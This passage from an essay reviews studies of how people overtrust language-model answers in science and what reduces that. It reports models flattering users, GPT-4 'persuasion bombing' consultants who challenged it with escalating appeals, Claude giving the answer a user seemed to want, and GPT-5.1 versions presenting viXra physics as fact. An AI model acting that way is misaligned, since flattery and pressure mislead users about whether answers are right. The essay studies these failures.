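3. Attach a description of the project without saying whose it is, and ask whether it is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is right.
4. Do not take a critical answer back to the original model, which may argue it away.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a project is sound. Suppose that 1 in 100 such projects is sound, and that the new model approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it would approve 9 sound ones and 198 unsound ones, so an approved project would have only about a 4% chance of being sound. The essay therefore recommends that people then state a measurable prediction, register it in advance and run an experiment that could prove them wrong.

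Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that a lot of good science starts without a hypothesis, and suggested asking instead whether the author has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Another reader recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They kept working on it, but warned that the advice could discourage people with sensible ideas. That is a real harm, though an hour with a new model does much less harm than three weeks like Brooks's. The choice of model also matters, and the essay's author later planned to stop recommending Gemini because it flattered users too readily, even with the neutral prompt.

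### Judging an answer by its explanation

Brooks did not know the subject and had to judge from the text in front of him. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question and, in most cases, an explanation. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

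The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which the participants could not see. The table shows how well each distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People who read its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

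The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader. Longer explanations made this slightly worse, if anything. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and people were more confident after reading the long ones, whether the answer was right or wrong. But their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

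Few of the participants were experts, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models. A scientist asking a question at the edge of their field may be in a similar position.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument but not enough to solve problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The shares of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

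| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Cases for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing the cases for and against an answer improved their judgement. The figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as those who saw both cases, but they did so by accepting more answers, both right and wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls false trust, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Each group made only about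 200 judgements, so a difference of 6 points could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that even the best groups misjudged about two answers in five.

People who can solve a problem themselves may not need a justification to judge an answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates each judged answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with a justification and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with the justification and 83.6% without it. The gap is only four judgements out of 152 in each condition, so the justifications probably had no effect.

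Zhu and colleagues then used three small models as readers so they could test many more answers. The models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students'. One experiment tested Tulu 3.1, an open model, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write replies that people prefer. Before this training, its justifications helped the readers catch 72% of the wrong answers that were hard to spot from the answer alone; afterwards, they helped catch 60%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to give the least helpful justifications. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent, which removes some of the signs that they are wrong.

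### Challenging the model

A doubtful reader can also ask the model to defend its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried this with GPT-4 while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg of MIT and Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, logged all 4,339 of the employees' prompts.

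When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 usually repeated it with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant's point and kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Holding to an answer is not a fault if the answer is right, and Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong one. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Schwartz had the opposite experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. Users can't reliably tell who is right from whether a model gives way or argues back, so they have to check the claim outside the conversation.

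### How researchers check, and where they stop

Academic researchers know in principle that a fluent answer can be wrong. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use a language model for a task they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The participants explained what they were doing as they worked for half an hour, then answered questions about it. Nine of the 16 said outright that they did not trust such models.

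What participants checked depended on the effort involved and on what they already knew. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. If a summary of a paper they knew contained a detail that seemed wrong, they went back to the original, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers. One participant accepted answers on an unfamiliar topic if they sounded plausible. People therefore tended to check unfamiliar material least, although that was where they were least able to notice a mistake.

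A successful check could also lead people to stop checking. One researcher looked up a quotation, found both halves of it in the paper and did not look up the next two quotations. Replies often began by paraphrasing the question, which made the rest seem relevant even when some of the papers they listed had little to do with the question.

Several of the checks went wrong.

| Check | What happened |
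|---|---|
| Asking the model for its sources | After three requests, a researcher had invented references in correct academic format |
| Opening a link | It led to a missing page or a different one |
| Searching a paper for the model's phrase | "Mind perception theory" was not there, because the paper wrote only "mind perception" |
| Relying on a tool's description of a paper | The tool wrongly labelled a study a systematic review, so the researcher discarded it |

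Skipping some of the checks was sensible. One participant noticed that a summary named GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V and let it pass because the difference did not affect the task. She did check where the data came from, which mattered much more. The study is small, and newer tools cite sources better, but people will still have to decide which claims are worth checking.

### Fringe physics in a professional tone

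Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, show that the style of an answer depends little on its content. They set up two versions of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They gave one version ten papers about gravitational waves and the other ten about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. All the papers came from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with other work. They spent about ten hours per topic choosing the papers and did not retrain the model.

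Two physicists marked the answers out of 10. Ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and the altered versions mostly scored between 0 and 2. When asked whether the fine-structure constant follows from the best way to pack spheres, an altered version answered that it does and described several models. The physicists answered that there is no known connection.

Collins and colleagues infer that lay readers would not notice, but they did not test any. Their evidence is that the three non-physicists among them say they could not have told the answers apart without help. Those three already knew how the answers had been produced, and one of them, the sociologist Harry Collins, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers. The conclusion is plausible, given how poorly people did in the other experiments, but it still needs to be tested on lay readers.

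The team also asked several ordinary models to write up a discovery in which a black hole merged with a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 times the Sun's mass, but only one or two of the models flagged the error. A scientist who puts a mistaken assumption into a question may therefore receive a well-written paper that repeats it.

### Losing the expertise that checking needs

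If people notice errors mainly in subjects they know, relying on models could gradually make them worse at checking. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists who use AI tools may come to believe they understand more than they do.

The danger seems greatest in the training of students. In *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, 4gravitons argues that the main point of a student's project is to train the student, who gains expertise by struggling through the mistakes. If models take over student projects like the one Schwartz gave Claude, fewer people may learn to spot an error like the one in that project's central formula.

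Some drudgery teaches students nothing. Leonhard Euler worked out long strings of digits by hand in the 18th century, and today's students do well without doing so. A second program can check digits, but Schwartz's judgement about which cross-checks to ask for is harder to replace. Students probably need to keep practising that kind of judgement even if a model does the algebra.

The experiments above show why expertise matters for checking a model's answers, but none followed people for long enough to see whether their skills declined.

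### The cost of too little trust

Experts can also make mistakes by ignoring a model that is more accurate than they are. If the models that beat neuroscientists on BrainBench made their errors independently of the experts, a model would be right about 72% of the time when the two disagreed. Similarly, when non-experts in the study by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and picked their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time.

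BCG's 2023 experiment with its consultants and GPT-4 found losses from trusting the model too little and from trusting it too much. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reports that about 90% of participants did better at brainstorming with the model, and that they did best when they left its output alone. Many presumably made it worse by editing. But the BCG Henderson Institute reports that on a business problem beyond GPT-4's ability, people who used it did 23% worse than people who worked without it. The right amount of trust depended on the task, and participants could not easily tell which kind of task they had.

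That boundary also changes over time. In 2026, 4gravitons named several unsolved problems in particle physics that AI would have to solve to be impressive, and expected them to need either enormous computing power or a new technique. Anthropic soon solved one for about $1,000 with Claude Science, a publicly available product, using a method that physicists had already published. A specialist who had tried an earlier model and given up on the idea would have missed a result that an ordinary research budget could cover.

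### What reduced overreliance

When a model is usually right, general suspicion leads people to reject mostly right answers. If a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a warning leads the user to reject 20 of the 100 at random, the user on average avoids 4 wrong answers and loses 16 right ones. A good intervention has to make people more suspicious of the wrong answers in particular.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. The same notice appeared at the bottom of Brooks's conversation throughout. In BCG's experiment, even participants who had received a warning did not challenge GPT-4's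 errors.

More specific help worked better. The table combines the review with results from the experiments above.

| Intervention | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Showing sources | People relied less on wrong answers | They have to open the sources, which may not support the claim |
| Describing where a system tends to fail | People caught more errors in three kinds of task | Somebody has to test the system first, and again after each update |
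| Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence | People could better tell right answers from wrong ones | Their own answers became no more accurate |
| Giving cases for and against | People accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 53% without an explanation | They accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full reasoning |
| Comparing a solution with the model's other attempts, then rewriting the justification | Model readers judged mathematical answers better | It takes extra computing, and the model may repeat its error every time |

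Steyvers and colleagues found a benefit from matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence, but only in a simulation. They showed people hedged and confident versions of the same answers, then kept only the judgements where the wording matched. Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit when they adjusted the wording for readers that were themselves language models. Only information from outside the original justification helped, such as a comparison with other attempts or, for factual questions, an external fact-check.

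When hedging worked, people in the simulation were better at recognising a doubtful answer, but most did not know enough to replace it with a better one. A scientist who does know enough can use the hedge to decide what to check.
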